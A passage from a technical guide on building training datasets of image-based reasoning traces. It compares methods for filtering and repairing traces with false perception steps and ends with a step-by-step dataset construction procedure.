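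This calculation treats all good traces as equally valuable, but a premise check doesn't remove them evenly. The losses would be largest for dense charts and complicated diagrams, whose traces make many claims that the verifier could wrongly reject, and for images that VLMs find hard to read, such as photographs of gauges, because the verifier makes more mistakes on them.

The answer check has already removed many questions whose answers depend closely on the image. A premise check can push the dataset further towards simple pictures with a few large labels. The student would then train on accurate descriptions, but almost all of them would be of easy images.

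The mix of questions can matter a great deal. In Bansal and colleagues' comparison, where the same model wrote all the traces, students trained on the worst of the six datasets scored 36.0% on average, and those trained on the best scored 40.1%. A builder should therefore record how many traces pass the check for each source and for each number of premises. If geometry problems fall from 30% of the dataset to 10%, it makes sense to generate more of them or repair the rejected traces before training.

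### Repairing a trace instead of discarding it

#### Regenerating the false step

In the self-reflection method of Uppaal and colleagues, a detector, usually Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finds the first perception step in a trace that doesn't match the image. The VLM that wrote the trace gets up to three attempts to rewrite that step, then rewrites the rest of the trace from there. The detector checks the new steps.

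The method greatly reduced the share of perception steps that a judge model marked as unfaithful:

| Model and benchmark | Unfaithful steps, before → after (%) | Accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9 → 3.1 | 30.7 → 37.3 |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2 → 1.4 | 41.3 → 41.7 |
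| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8 → 2.3 | 50.7 → 47.7 |

Accuracy usually rose as well, but OpenVLThinker answered about nine fewer of the 300 MMVP questions correctly after the repairs. People building a dataset could catch repairs that lead to a wrong answer by checking the answer again after each repair.

The detector flagged 5,532 steps. The models fixed 2,096 at the first attempt, 794 at the second and 425 at the third, but the other 2,217 (40%) still failed. The researchers suggest that the model probably couldn't see the detail well enough to describe it. Their procedure keeps the last attempt and moves on, which makes sense when a user is waiting for an answer, but for training data it would be better to discard the trace.

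The reduction in unfaithful steps may also look larger than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the steps to repair and Claude 4 Sonnet judged the results, and the two models may make the same mistakes. A rewritten step can pass because it is vaguer. "The line starts near the left end of the ruler" is less likely to be wrong than "the line starts at 0", but it can't be used to measure the line.

Uppaal and colleagues repaired traces while the models were answering questions and did not train a student on them. Their method would also have to change for caption bridging, because a text-only teacher can't use the image to correct itself. The builder would have to correct the caption and let the teacher continue from there.

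#### Making small corrections

Fang and colleagues used repaired traces for training. They gave Qwen3-VL-30B the image, the question, the reference answer and a trace written by the model they wanted to improve, and asked it to correct the trace with "precise, minimal modifications". They then used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. The corrected trace was the preferred response. The rejected responses were the uncorrected trace and two deliberately bad traces, one generated from a partly masked image and one generated with instructions to hallucinate.

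After this training, all five models described photographs more accurately. Across 300 images, the share of Orsta-R1's descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 40.7% to 35.3%. For R1-Onevision, it fell only from 36.7% to 35.0%, a difference of five images. The full method also trains the model on shortened traces, so these gains don't come from the corrections alone. In tests of partial versions with Orsta-R1, shortening alone lowered the share to 39.7%, and the full method without the deliberately bad traces lowered it to 37.0%. The corrected traces may therefore account for about half of the improvement.

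The correction step has the same weakness as a captioner that has seen the label. Qwen3-VL is prompted to bring the trace closer to both the image and the reference answer. If a trace reaches the right answer from wrong readings, the model can match the reference answer without correcting them. If the trace reaches a wrong answer, the model may change a correct reading to get the reference answer.

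The team also attached the reference answer to each corrected trace, whatever conclusion the trace had reached, which can hide errors the corrector missed. Suppose the corrector changes the start of the ruler line from 1 cm to 0 but leaves the end wrongly at 5 cm. Sound reasoning from those readings gives 5 cm, so an answer check would reject the trace. With "4 cm" attached, the trace would pass despite the remaining error. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3-VL failed to correct some traces satisfactorily.

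Small corrections can also leave later steps resting on the old premise. Suppose a chart has bars at 40 and 25, and the question is which is taller. The trace reads:

"The first bar is at 45 and the second is at 25. The first is 20 higher, so it is taller."

If the corrector changes only the 45 to 40, the bar readings are right, but the first bar is now 15 higher, not the 20 still written in the trace. The final answer is still correct, so the answer check passes a trace with a new arithmetic error. Regenerating everything after the corrected reading would avoid this, but it would require more new text and might introduce other mistakes.

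#### Inserting missing observations

*Learning When to Look* adds observations to existing traces. A VLM finds the points where the reasoning needs visual evidence and inserts a short description of the relevant detail. The description must be verifiable from the image, necessary for the next step, and leave the trace's logic unchanged.

After supervised training alone, the extra observations made no difference to average accuracy:

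| Training | Original traces (%) | Traces with observations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 56.1 |

The 2.3-point advantage in the second row also depended on a special reward that encourages observations after words such as "wait" or "verify". Without this reward, the model trained on traces with observations reached only 53.4%, slightly below the model trained on the original traces. Well-placed observations may therefore help accuracy, but the reward doesn't check whether they are true, so the result isn't evidence that the student describes images more faithfully.

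Insertion is a reasonable repair when a trace is sound but leaves out what it relies on. It is a poor way to correct a false premise, because it has to leave the original logic unchanged. If the corrector inserts "the line starts at 0" into a trace that later calculates 5 − 1, the trace contradicts itself.

#### When repair is worth the effort

The simplest repair is to delete a false detail that the reasoning never uses, such as the wrong material for a ruler, and leave the rest of the trace as it is. When the reasoning does use a false detail that came from the caption, correcting the caption is probably better than editing each trace, because the teacher can then write several new traces from the corrected caption.

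To see what repair might add, return to the accurate check, which rejected 8,400 bad traces and 5,950 good ones. Suppose that repair fixes 60% of the bad traces, and another 10% pass the second round of checks although they are still wrong. Suppose also that 80% of the wrongly rejected good traces pass this time. The builder gets back 10,640 traces, of which 840 are bad:

| Treatment of rejected traces | Traces kept | Contamination |
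|---|---|---|
| Discard all | 55,650 | 3.8% |
| Repair and check again | 66,290 | 4.4% |

Repair recovers most of the lost data but slightly raises contamination. It is most useful for the kinds of question that the filter removes too often. For questions that are easy to replace, writing a trace for a new image may take less work than repairing an old one.

### A procedure for building the dataset

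The following order puts the steps that need fewer resources first and withholds the label from the models that describe or verify the image. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, but the studies discussed here don't test the whole sequence on caption-based traces.

1. **Hide the answer from the captioner.** Give it the image and the question, and remove any intermediate text written by a model that had the label. This is reasoned advice. It keeps the answer check informative, but the captioner may miss details that the answer would have prompted it to look for.

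2. **Run the cheap checks first.** Compare printed numbers in the caption with the output of a text-recognition program, and compare charts with their source data if it is available. Do this before the teacher writes anything, so that one rejected caption saves several traces. Then apply the answer check. Combining a caption test with the answer check has improved students in self-training, while the answer check on its own had mixed results in *HONEYBEE*. The order is reasoned advice, based on cost.

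3. **Verify the premises that the answer uses.** List them, including unstated ones, and ask a VLM from a different family open questions about each. Don't show it the caption, the trace or the label. Tests of EVPV found that separately extracted visual facts help a judge recognise wrong steps. Using such a verifier to filter caption-based traces is a reasoned extension of that work. Set the threshold according to how much harm a false description would do in the student's intended use.

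4. **Repair or drop the rejected traces.** Correct the caption, have the teacher rewrite everything from the first affected step, and repeat the answer and premise checks. Drop the trace after three failed attempts. Uppaal and colleagues tested local rewriting with a limit of three attempts, but only while models were answering questions. Applying it to training data, and dropping the failures, is reasoned advice.

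5. **Audit a sample by hand.** Have people compare about 200 randomly chosen traces with their images, after all filtering and repair. Include repaired traces as a separate group, since they may have a higher error rate. The sampling method is standard statistics. If one source or group is much worse than the rest, return to the earlier steps for that group before training on it.

6. **Test the student on faithfulness as well as accuracy.** Train one student on the filtered traces and another on an equally large random sample of the unfiltered ones, matched for question type and trace length. Without this matching, a change in the mix of questions could look like an effect of the filter. Measure accuracy, then have people or a tested judge count false perception steps on new images. Researchers have tested such judges against human labels, but this particular comparison is reasoned advice.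 If the two students are equally accurate and the filtered one describes images more truthfully, the filter has done its job for any use where people read the traces. If neither measure improves, the builder can loosen the filter and spend the money on better captions or more varied questions.
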